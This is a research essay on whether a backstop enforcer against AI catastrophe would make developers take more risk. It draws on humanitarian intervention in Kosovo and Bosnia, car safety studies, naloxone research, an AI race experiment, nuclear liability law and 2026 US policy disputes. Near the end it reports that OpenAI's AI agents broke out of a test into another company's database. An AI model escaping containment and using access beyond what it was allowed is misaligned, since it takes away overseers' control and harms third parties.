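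NATO began bombing in March 1999. Serb and Yugoslav forces expelled 850,000 Albanians within weeks and killed about 10,000 people. After eleven weeks Serbia agreed to withdraw. The rebels told Kuperman that they had no regrets, because they got rid of Serbian rule with less loss than they had expected.

A newspaper described the Kosovo Albanians' plan in 1993, almost five years before the rebellion, so they didn't invent it afterward, as the winners of a war have an incentive to do. The early date also shows that hoping for rescue was not enough to make them rebel. The United States threatened Serbia over Kosovo as early as December 1992, yet the Albanians stayed peaceful until after looted weapons became available from neighboring Albania in 1997. Kuperman replies that the weapons let the rebels carry out the plan, since the weapons were never enough to defeat the Serbs. This seems right,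 but it makes Kosovo evidence that hope of rescue and access to weapons together led to rebellion.

### Why didn't the threat restrain the other side?

Cetinyan (2002) argues that outside intervention should mainly change the terms of a settlement, not the chance of war. If a rebel group expects rescue, the government should expect it too, and should make a better offer. In its survey of the debate, *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) describes this as one of the most prominent objections to the moral hazard argument.

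Suppose a government and a minority are arguing over revenue worth 100. Without outside help, the minority would win a war one time in ten, so it would accept an offer of about 10. If the prospect of rescue raises its chance of winning to one in two, it will hold out for about 50. But the government can see this and avoid a war by offering the minority 50, which is better for the government than fighting a war it would lose half the time.

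This no longer works if the two sides disagree about how likely a rescue is. If the minority thinks it has an even chance of winning and the government still thinks the chance is one in ten, the government will offer 10 and the minority will fight. Something like this happened in Bosnia. American officials hoped that recognizing the new state would deter the Serbs. The Muslims took recognition as a promise of protection, but the Serbs attacked anyway.

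Kuperman gives several other reasons why a threat of intervention might influence rebels but not the state. Leaders may lose power at home if they compromise, or both sides may regard any compromise as a loss and gamble to avoid it. A state may also fight one group to discourage others, even if it expects outsiders to intervene.

Threats of intervention restrained Serbia at first. In 1998 its forces apparently limited their violence in Kosovo to avoid provoking NATO, killing about 700 people, compared with tens of thousands in Bosnia in 1992. In October 1998, when the United States threatened air strikes, Serbia accepted a ceasefire and withdrew troops. The KLA used the ceasefire to retake territory and attack again, and Serbia resumed its campaign. Serbia then refused to sign a peace plan that could have led to its losing Kosovo, and NATO carried out its threat to bomb. Serbia became far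 more violent, carrying out mass expulsions, only after the bombing had started.

If outsiders promised less rescue in order to discourage rebels, they might also embolden governments. Kuperman, in *Mitigating the Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008), points out that the prospect of intervention may stop a state from attacking at all, whereas fire insurance doesn't make fires less likely. He therefore recommends reforming intervention rather than abolishing it.

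### Rebellions that never happened

Most mistreated groups don't rebel. Kuperman cites figures from Gurr showing that in 1995 only 22 of the world's 268 disadvantaged ethnic or communal groups were engaged in substantial violent rebellion. He takes this to mean that grievance alone can't explain rebellion. The figures also suggest that most groups either don't expect rescue or aren't tempted by it. They don't show whether the promise of intervention made rebellion more common, which would require comparing groups that hoped for rescue with groups that didn't.

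Kuperman chose Bosnia and Kosovo as places where groups did rebel, so they can't provide this comparison. A fair test would also include groups that expected rescue and stayed peaceful. Kuperman presents them as illustrations of the theory and leaves a test on more cases for later work.

By contrast, a broader study, *Resolving Civil Wars Before they Start* (Beardsley, Cunningham and White, 2017), found that UN Security Council action makes movements for self-determination less likely to escalate to civil war. If international attention mainly encouraged rebels, we would expect more escalation. But the Council can act in many ways short of military rescue, so this is weak evidence about rescue. The two findings are compatible if outside involvement usually calms disputes but occasionally makes one much worse.

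### Which interventions make war more likely?

Meirowitz and colleagues model a government and a challenger dividing a prize. The challenger secretly decides whether to arm. The government then makes one offer, and the challenger either accepts it or fights. Outsiders aren't players in the model, but their policies change how destructive war is, how much weapons cost and who is likely to win.

The government wants to offer only what an unarmed challenger would accept. If it always did so, the challenger would gain by arming and fighting. If it always made a generous offer, the challenger could get the same offer without paying for weapons. The challenger therefore arms only some of the time, the government makes the generous offer only some of the time, and war breaks out when an armed challenger receives the low offer.

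The following example puts invented numbers into their formulas. The prize is worth 100 and arming costs 6. An armed challenger wins 40% of wars and an unarmed one wins 10%. War destroys 50% of the prize if the challenger is armed and 30% if not. The table shows what happens if outsiders reduce the destruction to 30% and 10% respectively, or instead make weapons more expensive.

| Policy | Challenger arms | Government makes the low offer | Chance of war | Average loss from arming and war |
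|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 21% | 46% | 9.5% | 6 |
| War is less destructive | 39% | 32% | 12.2% | 6 |
| Weapons cost 12 | 21% | 92% | 19% | 12 |
| Weapons cost 14 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Making war less destructive encourages the challenger to arm. The government responds by making generous offers more often, but war still becomes more likely. Although each war does less damage, the average loss stays at exactly 6 because the extra weapons and wars again offset the entire benefit.

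An arms embargo can backfire too. If it doubles the cost of weapons, the government becomes more willing to risk the low offer, and the chance of war doubles. War disappears only once the embargo pushes the cost above 13, because arming is then no longer worthwhile. By the same reasoning, Meirowitz and colleagues suggest that the United States may make war less likely by selling arms to Taiwan at a discount.

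Help that benefits only armed challengers, such as advanced military training, makes war slightly less likely. The challenger arms more often, but the government is more generous because it fears facing a stronger opponent. This result assumes that the government can't see whether the challenger has armed. An enforcer with worldwide surveillance could tell the government, and in the model the two sides have no reason to fight once they know each other's strength.

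This model omits the challenger's choice of whether to provoke a massacre and the government's choice of how brutally to fight. *Penalizing Atrocities* (Kydd 2022) adds the government's choice. In Kydd's model, a government and rebels decide whether to fight, and the government decides how many atrocities to commit to win. Outsiders can strengthen the weaker side in the hope of forcing negotiations, or punish the government for killing civilians.

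An earlier version, *Subsidizing Rebels, Taxing Atrocities* (Kydd 2017), assumes that both sides would rather gamble on victory than accept a compromise, because cautious people rarely start rebellions and a compromise leaves each side open to betrayal later. Under this assumption, strengthening the rebels encourages them to keep fighting but doesn't persuade the government to concede, and the government commits more atrocities to make up for its lost advantage. In one dataset, civil wars that ended in victory lasted about six years on average, while those that ended in negotiation lasted 15. But this is weak evidence that balancing the sides prolongs wars, because a war that neither side can win would tend to last longer anyway.

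Punishing atrocities also gives rebels less reason to avoid war, because they expect the government to fight more cleanly. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a war that would kill 100,000 people. If punishment cuts the deaths to 40,000 but raises the chance of war to 15%, the expected number of deaths falls from 10,000 to 6,000. If the chance of war rises to 30% instead, expected deaths rise to 12,000. Kydd finds that punishment is more likely to save lives if atrocities do little to help the government win and if the rebels care little about civilian deaths. Such rebels would have fought anyway, so the prospect of fewer atrocities encourages them less.

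Kydd uses the model to explain American policy in Syria, where aid to the rebels failed to produce negotiations but threats and limited strikes deterred the government from using chemical weapons.

*The Road to Hell* (Kydd and Straus 2013) presents a model in which the outsider is also a player. The government and the rebels first try to reach an agreement. If they fail, the government chooses a level of atrocities, and the outsider then decides whether to intervene. Kydd and Straus conclude that a stronger commitment to stop atrocities will lower their expected level if the outsider is fairly neutral and decision makers also stand to lose in other ways from the killing. Neutrality matters because rebels have less to gain from provoking an intervention that won't help them win.

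Those other penalties can be hard to impose. Kydd points out in the 2017 paper that international courts can punish leaders only after they lose power or accept a settlement, so leaders who have committed crimes may fight on to avoid trial.

*Interventions and Conflict Incentives* (2009) suggests that the best policy may sometimes be to intervene at random. Suppose a rebel group gains 100 if outsiders rescue it and loses 100 if they don't. It will rebel if it thinks the chance of rescue is above 50%. The government gains 50 by attacking the group if nobody intervenes but loses 100 if somebody does, so it will attack if it thinks the chance is below a third. If both think the chance is 40%, neither starts a war. Guaranteeing rescue would lead the group to rebel, and ruling it out would lead the government to attack.

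An enforcer against catastrophe couldn't use this method, because it would have to let some massacres happen. It could try to get the same effect by always stopping the killing but varying what the rebels gain from the intervention. If rescue saved a group's members but won them no territory, the group would have little reason to seek it.

### Protected governments and emboldened allies

Governments can count on rescue too. Cunningham (2016), in *Preventing Civil War*, studied governments that a stronger state might defend against their own people. Dissidents who expect an overwhelming intervention on the government's side see almost no chance of winning, so they don't start a civil war. But the government then has less to fear from its people and less reason to treat them well. Cunningham found that states in more hierarchical relationships with a stronger state, where such a rescue was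 more likely, had fewer civil wars but more repression and more dissent of other kinds.

In the worked model's terms, this looks like a partial offset if civil war is the only harm that counts. But the repression is itself a harm to the people living under these governments. An enforcer that kept every rebellion from becoming a large war could have a similar effect, because a government might abuse its people more while staying below the enforcer's threshold.

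Military alliances raise the same problem between states. A defense pact may deter an enemy, but it may also encourage the protected ally to provoke that enemy. According to Meirowitz and colleagues, Snyder and Diesing (1977) treated this tension as central to the problem of protecting another state. A protector can try to limit the risk of provocation by being vague about when it will fight. Benson (2012) notes that many alliances seem deliberately ambiguous on this point, which gives a junior partner less reason to start a conflict in the hope of drawing the protector in.

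A protector has more trouble restraining an ally that knows it won't be abandoned. In 1998 NATO said publicly that it didn't want to become the KLA's air force, but it later bombed Serbia and helped the KLA toward its goal. An enforcer would find it even harder to threaten abandonment, because it would have to stop a catastrophe no matter who had provoked it. It would need to restrain reckless states by other means, such as disarming both sides or refusing to defend anything a state gained by provocation.

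### If the rescuer always came in time

Much of the harm that Kuperman describes comes from slow and unreliable rescue. Bosnia's leaders greatly overestimated how quickly help would come, much like the actor in the worked model who overrates the enforcer's catch rate. An enforcer that stopped the killing at once might still encourage more groups to rebel, but far fewer people would die. If it had a clear mandate and a public record, governments and rebels would also have less to disagree about, so its effects should shift toward the terms of settlements, as Cetinyan argued.

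Those settlements could still depend heavily on what the enforcer did after stopping a massacre. A rebel group would gain little by provoking a massacre if the enforcer then let the state restore control by ordinary policing. But if the enforcer kept the state's forces out of the territory, any group that could provoke a massacre could use the enforcer to secede.

An AI laboratory is unlikely to seek intervention as the KLA did, because it would usually gain nothing from having its model shut down. Serbia's behavior is more relevant. Serbia kept its violence below the level it thought would bring in NATO, and Kuperman notes that other states may instead escalate quickly to finish before outsiders can react. A laboratory could likewise keep a dangerous project just under the enforcer's threshold, or rush to complete it if it thought the enforcer was slow.

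## Do people take more risk when a rescuer or a technical fix stands by?

Wars are too few and too different from one another to show how strongly people respond to protection. Car crashes and drug overdoses are common enough for researchers to measure what happens when a safety device or rescue drug becomes available. These cases involve individual drivers and drug users rather than governments or laboratories, but they give some idea of how much of the added safety people offset by taking more risk.

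### Seat belts and airbags

In 1966 the United States introduced its first safety regulations for cars, which required seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes, and steering columns that absorb some of the force of a crash. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many people would have died on the roads without these rules and compared that with how many did. He concluded that drivers had responded to the rules by taking more risks.

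In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he summarises the result as more but milder accidents, with no change in the number of drivers killed. For drivers, the extra accidents would then have fully offset the added protection. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, describes the finding differently, as fewer deaths inside cars cancelled by more deaths outside them. On that account, drivers still benefited from the protection, and the added deaths were among pedestrians.

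Peltzman now calls the study "primitive" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. It relied on national trends from years when a lot besides car design was changing. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also used data over time and found some offsetting behaviour, but the direct effect of the devices appeared to be much larger. Peltzman says his critics accept that people respond to safety rules and disagree with him only about how much.

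Seat belt laws provide a better test, because American states adopted them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that belts saved lives, though fewer than the government's road safety agency had assumed. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data and found that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9%.

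A driver's seat belt doesn't protect pedestrians or cyclists, so if belts made people drive recklessly, pedestrian and cyclist deaths should have risen. In the main estimates they didn't. When Anderson and colleagues gave more weight to populous states, however, deaths outside cars rose in three of four versions of the estimate after states moved from a weaker law to a stronger one. Riskier driving may offset a small part of the belts' benefit, but nowhere near all of it.

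The best-known modern evidence for a full offset is less convincing than it looks. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, while airbags and antilock brakes were spreading. About 270 drivers switched to a car with an airbag during the study, and about as many switched to one with antilock brakes. Cautious drivers were more likely to buy both, which could make a useless device look effective. After allowing for this, Winston and colleagues found no significant effect of either device on collisions or injuries, and inferred that drivers had traded the extra safety for quicker trips.

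But the sample contained only 16 crashes that caused an evident injury or worse. Between 12% and 32% of the cars had airbags, depending on the year, so one would expect airbag cars to account for two to five of them. Government engineers had estimated that airbags would cut the chance of injury by 20%, which here means at most about one fewer such crash. A study this size couldn't have detected that benefit even if nobody had changed how they drove.

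The result for collisions is also ambiguous. Airbags can't prevent collisions, so if they made people drive faster, collisions should have increased. Winston and colleagues found no significant increase. Antilock brakes should prevent some collisions but apparently didn't, which is consistent with drivers taking enough extra risk to cancel the benefit. It is also consistent with many drivers not knowing how to use the brakes properly, a possibility Winston and colleagues mention. They had no data on speed that could have settled the matter.

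### Racing drivers

Stock car racing avoids many of these difficulties. In NASCAR, the main American series, the organisers dictate the safety equipment, the cars are similar, and the same drivers return to the same tracks. In *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, Sobel and Nesbit (2007) studied races from 1972 to 1993 and found strong evidence that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. Sobel told Insurance Journal that there were more accidents but fewer injuries, so the recklessness offset only part of the safety gain.

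Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied one major safety rule and found that it led to more accidents on the track. Serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, according to a passage quoted in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, so the extra accidents again offset only part of the rule's benefit to drivers. Spectators and pit crews, whom the rule did not protect, faced more danger.

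A third study, by Andrew Maness, covers 662 races from 1994 to 2013. According to the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014), the study found that a 10% improvement in driver safety made drivers up to 3.8% more reckless. A neck restraint, softer walls and a redesigned car together increased the number of wrecked cars by 3.6%.

Only the research on Formula One reports a full offset. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior* finds that the safety changes of 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties about the same. The drivers' response was larger when the analysis covered only changes in the chance that an accident would be fatal. The theory of offset predicts this for measures that only make accidents less deadly. The result is a little worrying for the enforcer, which also acts only after something has gone wrong.

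Racing drivers probably respond more to added safety than commuters do because they have more to gain from taking risks. A commuter who drives faster gets home a few minutes earlier, while a racing driver may win. AI laboratories are closer to racing drivers. Their risk-taking could also hurt bystanders, as racing drivers' can hurt pit crews. The enforcer would protect bystanders from catastrophe, but not from accidents too small to meet its threshold.

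Insurance, unlike these devices, shifts part of the loss to somebody else, and the evidence on it points to moral hazard in the ordinary sense. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, examined all the American states from 1970 to 1998, when many made car insurance compulsory, and found that insurance increased traffic deaths. Drivers evidently became less careful even though they could still die in a crash. But unlike an airbag or an enforcer, insurance doesn't make crashes less deadly, so even a small loss of care leads to extra deaths.

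### Reviving people after an overdose

The drug naloxone reverses an overdose of heroin or another opioid by restoring the person's breathing. It is closer to a backstop enforcer than an airbag is, because someone else has to step in after things have gone wrong, and the person may die without that help. How often it prevents a death depends on how often someone is there to give it. It can also throw a regular opioid user into sudden withdrawal.

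From about the 1990s, community programs in the United States gave naloxone to people who use drugs, and states later passed laws that made it easier to get. Doleac and Mukherjee (2022), in *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime*, compared states that passed these laws at different times. Opioid-related emergency room visits and thefts rose, and deaths did not measurably fall. An earlier version, *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (2018), reported 14% more opioid deaths in the Midwest. Their explanation was that each use had become less dangerous but people were using more. If so, the extra use cancelled out the safety gain on average and more than cancelled it out in the Midwest.

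Emergency visits and thefts could both rise without anyone taking more risk with drugs, though, because naloxone keeps people alive. Someone who would have died at home may now go to hospital, and may overdose again a few months later or commit thefts.

Other researchers dispute the findings themselves. Rees, Sabia and colleagues (2019), in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, used death records from 1999 to 2014 and found that naloxone laws were associated with 9 to 11% fewer opioid deaths and no increase in recreational use of prescription painkillers. Alexeev (2026), in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, argues that the 2022 paper misdates some laws, uses internet search data of unverifiable origin, and miscalculates statistical significance. After correcting these problems, Alexeev finds no increase in emergency admissions.

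That removes much of the evidence for a full offset, but it doesn't show how many lives the laws saved. States were changing their laws while the opioid epidemic was rapidly getting worse. According to *Effectiveness of naloxone distribution in community settings to reduce opioid overdose deaths*, American opioid deaths rose from 33,091 in 2015 to 80,411 in 2021. When deaths rise that fast, misdating a law by a year could change its estimated effect a good deal.

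Asking drug users what they do avoids this problem. Colledge-Frisby, Rathnayake and colleagues (2023), in *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training*, used yearly interviews with 189 people in and around Melbourne who had learned to use naloxone and received a supply. They injected an average of 10.0 times a week before the training and 12.9 times after it. Once the researchers accounted for changes in things like housing, income and drug treatment, people injected 9% less often after the training, a difference that could easily be chance. There was also no clear change in how often people used drugs alone, when nobody could revive them.

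However, the results are compatible with anything from a 31% fall in injecting to a 20% rise. If naloxone made each overdose 10% less likely to kill, an 11% rise in overdoses would cancel the benefit, and the results don't rule out a rise of that size in injecting. The training also teaches people to rescue others, so it protects them directly only if someone nearby can use the naloxone on them.

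The review *Does naloxone provision lead to increased substance use?*, by Tse, Djordjevic and colleagues, found five studies that tracked heroin use after people received naloxone. None found an increase and some found a small decrease, though few accounted for other differences that might explain the result. More recently, *Pharmacy Naloxone Standing Order and Community Opioid Fatality Rates Over Time* supported letting pharmacies dispense naloxone without an individual prescription, and described its results as consistent with earlier work against the moral hazard claim. Naloxone seems to have little effect on how much risk people take, and it may have none.

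One reason could be that the rescue itself is unpleasant. *Nobody Wants to Be Narcan'd* reports interviews in which people revived with naloxone described vomiting and pain all over the body, which one called the worst pain of his life. They said they would go to great lengths to avoid being given naloxone, though they would still want someone to save them. A well-designed enforcer would aim for roughly this kind of intervention, which people want available but try to avoid needing.

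It is also possible that many of these drug users weren't limiting their use out of fear of death in the first place. They said the availability of naloxone didn't affect their decision to use opioids.

### Expecting other people to slacken

Everyone interviewed for *Nobody Wants to Be Narcan'd* denied taking more risks because of naloxone, but some thought that other users might. Colledge-Frisby and colleagues report that some Australian pharmacists also worried that people would feel comfortable using more opioids if they had naloxone. But they also mention an American study in which people in residential treatment did report some riskier behaviour by themselves or their friends. People may also be reluctant to admit to recklessness.

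Still, the belief that a safeguard makes other people less careful seems to be more common than good evidence that it does, and the belief can have its own effects. A pharmacist who holds it may be slower to hand out a lifesaving drug. It could do more damage among competitors. Suppose two laboratories would each test as carefully under an enforcer as before, but each expects the other to test less and get ahead. Both might then cut their testing to keep up, though the guarantee alone would not have led either to do so.

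### Risk and rivalry in an AI race game

The AI race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han is relevant to this possibility. The analysis covers 338 people recruited online, each playing a company in a race against one other company. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which every round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had advanced furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Unsafe development was faster but risked a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, and a player who chose unsafe development in half the rounds faced half the maximum.

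The risk level should have mattered a great deal to anyone trying to earn as much as possible. The table applies the game's rules to a race of nine rounds, the expected length, against a rival who always chooses safe development.

| Maximum risk | Always safe | Unsafe once | Unsafe every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 |

One unsafe choice is enough to win, and it is well worth making at every level of risk. Further unsafe choices do players almost no harm at 10% risk but are ruinous at 90%. Yet players chose unsafe development 64% of the time at 10% risk and 56% at both 60% and 90%. Their willingness to gamble in a separate lottery task did not predict how they played.

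The rival's last move predicted players' choices much better. In one of the main analyses, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. This makes sense in a game where players have to take risks to keep up with a reckless rival. The association doesn't prove cause and effect, because each player's moves also depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race.

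The evidence that falling behind made players reckless is weaker. When both sides had just played safe, players who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and only barely. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, however, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were more likely to make another.

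If the level of risk affects behavior this little, a guarantee that lowers the risk should also have little effect. A guarantee that caught 90% of setbacks would cut a 90% risk to 9%, so comparing the 90% and 10% groups gives a rough idea of the effect. At the average rates of unsafe play, a winner's chance of a setback would be about 51% in the high-risk group and 6.4% in the low-risk group. If the low-risk group had played as carefully as the high-risk group, its chance would have been 5.6%, so the extra recklessness offset only a small part of the added safety.

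This result is encouraging, but the two groups weren't properly matched. The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing how people played in the other two, and 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 34% of the rest. The stakes were a few pounds, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The game also held the rivalry fixed, so we can't learn from it how people would play if they believed a guarantee had made their rivals more reckless.

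## Do AI developers already expect someone else to catch their failures?

Unlike the players in the race game, who had nobody to rescue them, real AI developers have several partial backstops. None of these could reliably stop a catastrophe, though, and most would only pay for the damage afterwards.

| Backstop | Status in December 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial insurance | Exists, but mostly excludes catastrophes | Pays afterwards |
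| Lawsuits | Possible, but the law is unsettled | Make the developer pay afterwards |
| Government rescue and disaster relief | Nobody has promised it, but developers may expect it | Mostly pays afterwards |
| Public indemnity for AI disasters | Proposal from 2024 | Charges developers beforehand, pays afterwards |
| Insurer owned by the AI companies | Proposal from 2026 | Sets standards beforehand, pays afterwards |
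| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary agreement from September 2026 | Audits beforehand, without penalties |

Commercial insurance is unlikely to make developers careless about catastrophes, because it hardly covers them. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, existing policies probably pay for most of the small accidents so far, such as chatbots giving false information. But they exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and critical infrastructure failures, and they limit the payment for each claim.

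The US government comes closest to being an enforcer. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that President Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if AI models get out of hand. But prosecutors usually act after harm has occurred, so a developer could hardly count on them to catch a dangerous model in time.

### Why developers would bear little of the cost anyway

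A company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer is worth $60 billion and a catastrophe would do $2 trillion of damage. A $1 billion precaution that lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point would save the world $20 billion on average but the developer only $0.6 billion, so a developer that looked only at the money would skip it. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because a court can't make it pay in full.

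Environmental accidents provide strong evidence of this problem, and a study of oil drilling suggests that compulsory insurance can reduce it. It is less clear how much it affects the largest AI developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* asks whether they could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers would cover. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid that much. OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from nervous investors, and many smaller start-ups would probably have gone bankrupt. The article concludes that other problems, such as the race for market share, matter more.

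However, the $20 billion reflects what insurers can afford, not how much damage AI could do. No company could pay for a disaster that killed millions of people, and after human extinction there would be no courts. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) calls this an extreme judgment-proof problem. Trout, who also wrote the 2025 article, now works for a company that insures AI and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

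Developers have reasons besides money to be careful, since their own staff would also die in a large enough catastrophe. According to the 2025 article, Sam Altman and Elon Musk probably wouldn't run OpenAI and xAI much differently if the companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

A developer with little to lose from a catastrophe already takes little care, so a guarantee can't reduce its care by much. In the worked model, an actor with a private loss of 5 instead of 100 causes a catastrophe 20% of the time without an enforcer. If a free enforcer then catches 90% of near-catastrophes, the actor stops spending on care altogether, but catastrophes still fall to 10% because the enforcer prevents more of them than the actor's care did.

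### Charity hazard

Charity hazard means taking less care because one expects public help after a disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that AI developers will be subject to it if a disaster would be large enough to force the government to respond and the government considers the industry too important to the economy or national security to let it fail. The article assumes that AI disasters could be that large until researchers can rule out dangers such as AI-assisted biological attacks. It also says governments are increasingly likely to see the industry as indispensable.

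The government might help a developer without bailing it out, by containing the damage and supporting the victims at public expense, or by giving the developer cheap loans and new contracts. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill of 2010, the companies responsible seem to have received little such help, though they did rely on the government's emergency services.

Public backstops don't always make people careless. The US government prices its flood insurance poorly, which would probably encourage carelessness if not for quirks in how people think about floods. But there is some evidence that the federal backstop for terrorism insurance has created moral hazard among the insurers it protects.

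A developer might also expect a disaster to bring punishment. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, regulators became much stricter with the whole American nuclear industry. After Fukushima in 2011, Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years. The 2025 article points out that the more one expects this kind of backlash, the less one should expect a rescue.

Still, a government could do both, as many did when they rescued banks in 2008 and then regulated them more strictly. A backlash would hit careful developers along with the one that caused the disaster. If three equally large developers shared the losses from the backlash, each would count only a third of them when deciding how careful to be.

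In charity hazard, people mainly expect help after the damage is done. That expectation could make a developer less afraid of a disaster it would survive, but it is no reason to relax about one that would kill everyone. A backstop enforcer would give the developer such a reason by guaranteeing to prevent that disaster.

### Price-Anderson and a public indemnity for AI

The US nuclear industry has had a public backstop since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Insurers would cover only $60 million per plant, so the government promised another $500 million and capped the operator's liability at the total. Operators paid the government a fee based only on a plant's maximum power output. Trout points out that the fee could not have encouraged any precaution except building a smaller plant.

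From 1975 Congress gradually replaced the government's promise with the industry's own money. Under the limits in force from 2024, each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor. With some 95 reactors, the insurance and the owners' contributions come to about $16 billion. If an accident cost more than that, Congress would have to decide whether to provide more.

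The owner of a single reactor would therefore pay only about 1% of the shared layer after its own accident. This gives it less reason to be careful, but gives the other owners a reason to watch it. They didn't watch each other effectively until after Three Mile Island, perhaps because they would owe nothing until an accident happened. The industry then set up an institute to inspect plants and a customer-owned insurer. The insurer accepts only members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. The institute once got a plant owner's chief executive dismissed by passing on warnings that the company had ignored.

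Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes similar rules for AI. Developers would be solely liable for a catastrophe, even if they had not been negligent, and would have to carry insurance up to a cap. Bankruptcy already limits what a developer can pay, so a cap well above that limit, with compulsory insurance, would make developers pay for more of the risk than they do now and should not make them more careless.

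Trout's other 2024 paper proposes a public indemnity for disasters too large to insure. Anyone training a model above a certain size would have to pay the government a fee for each training run, based on its estimated risk. For example, if a run had a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the fee might be $1 billion. Halving the risk would save the developer $500 million immediately, even if no disaster ever happened.

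The government would estimate the damage from each kind of disaster and regularly survey experts to estimate the probabilities. Developers would take part because they know the most about their models, but they would have a reason to understate the danger. To encourage honesty, the scheme would reward answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted. It could also ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. The fees would help fund safety research, and projects that many developers supported would receive larger public contributions.

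The government couldn't pay out after human extinction either, so for the worst risks the fee would in effect be a tax on danger. Its advantage is that a developer would have to pay it before training began, even though a backstop enforcer would remove much of the developer's fear of catastrophe. It's unclear whether experts can estimate such risks well enough to set the fee.

More recently, *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, by Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist (2026), proposed a mutual insurer for the leading AI companies. The insurer would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Because the companies' own money would be at risk, each would have a reason to care about the others' failures before a disaster, whereas nuclear operators began to care only after one.

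### The dispute over a liability shield

In September 2026, AI companies and the US government argued publicly about who should be responsible for AI's dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He warned that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom.

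AI companies had also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Competition law can prevent rivals from agreeing to limit what they develop, and the exemption would have let them slow down together. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators tried to add such an exemption for AI to a defense bill.

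Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused AI labs of warning about extinction while asking for a "liability shield". In an interview described in *Government will not be 'liability shield' for AI labs amid safety standoff* (Pringle, 2026), he said that the government would not absolve the labs of responsibility and that they "can slow down any time they want to." He also blamed OpenAI's management for an incident in which the company's AI agents broke out of a test and into another company's database.

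The two sides may have been talking about different kinds of liability. A shield against victims' claims would reduce a developer's own losses from a failure and could make it less careful. An antitrust exemption would not change what the developer owed its victims. Its main danger is that companies might use it to limit competition for their own benefit, as the administration's phrase "moat-digging" implies.

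The companies' leaders also publicly described safety as partly their own job. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Fortune that it would be "insane" for companies not to change how they work and for governments not to add guardrails. Both men have a reason to sound responsible in public, so their statements are weak evidence of what developers privately expect.

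Bessent's refusal may do little to make developers careful. Eastland reports that it is unsettled whether developers or their customers are responsible when an AI agent causes harm, and that legal experts doubt existing laws are strong enough. Trout argues that governments can't credibly promise not to rescue a critical industry. AI developers might give Bessent's statement as little weight as investors gave central bankers' denials of the put.

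The administration still relies on liability. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks argued that product liability should discipline AI companies and that they should not need official approval for their models. On October 9 the government's new AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but didn't specify the penalty for failing to do so.

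Later that month, AI safety advocates objected to a leaked bill from Anthropic because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The company said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The dispute was about stopping a danger before it causes harm, which liability can only encourage developers to do.

### What makes laboratories hurry?

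A laboratory can slow down by itself, as Bessent said, but this might achieve little. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan models three laboratories that choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Faster research improves a laboratory's chance of winning the prize of commercial leadership but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys all three.

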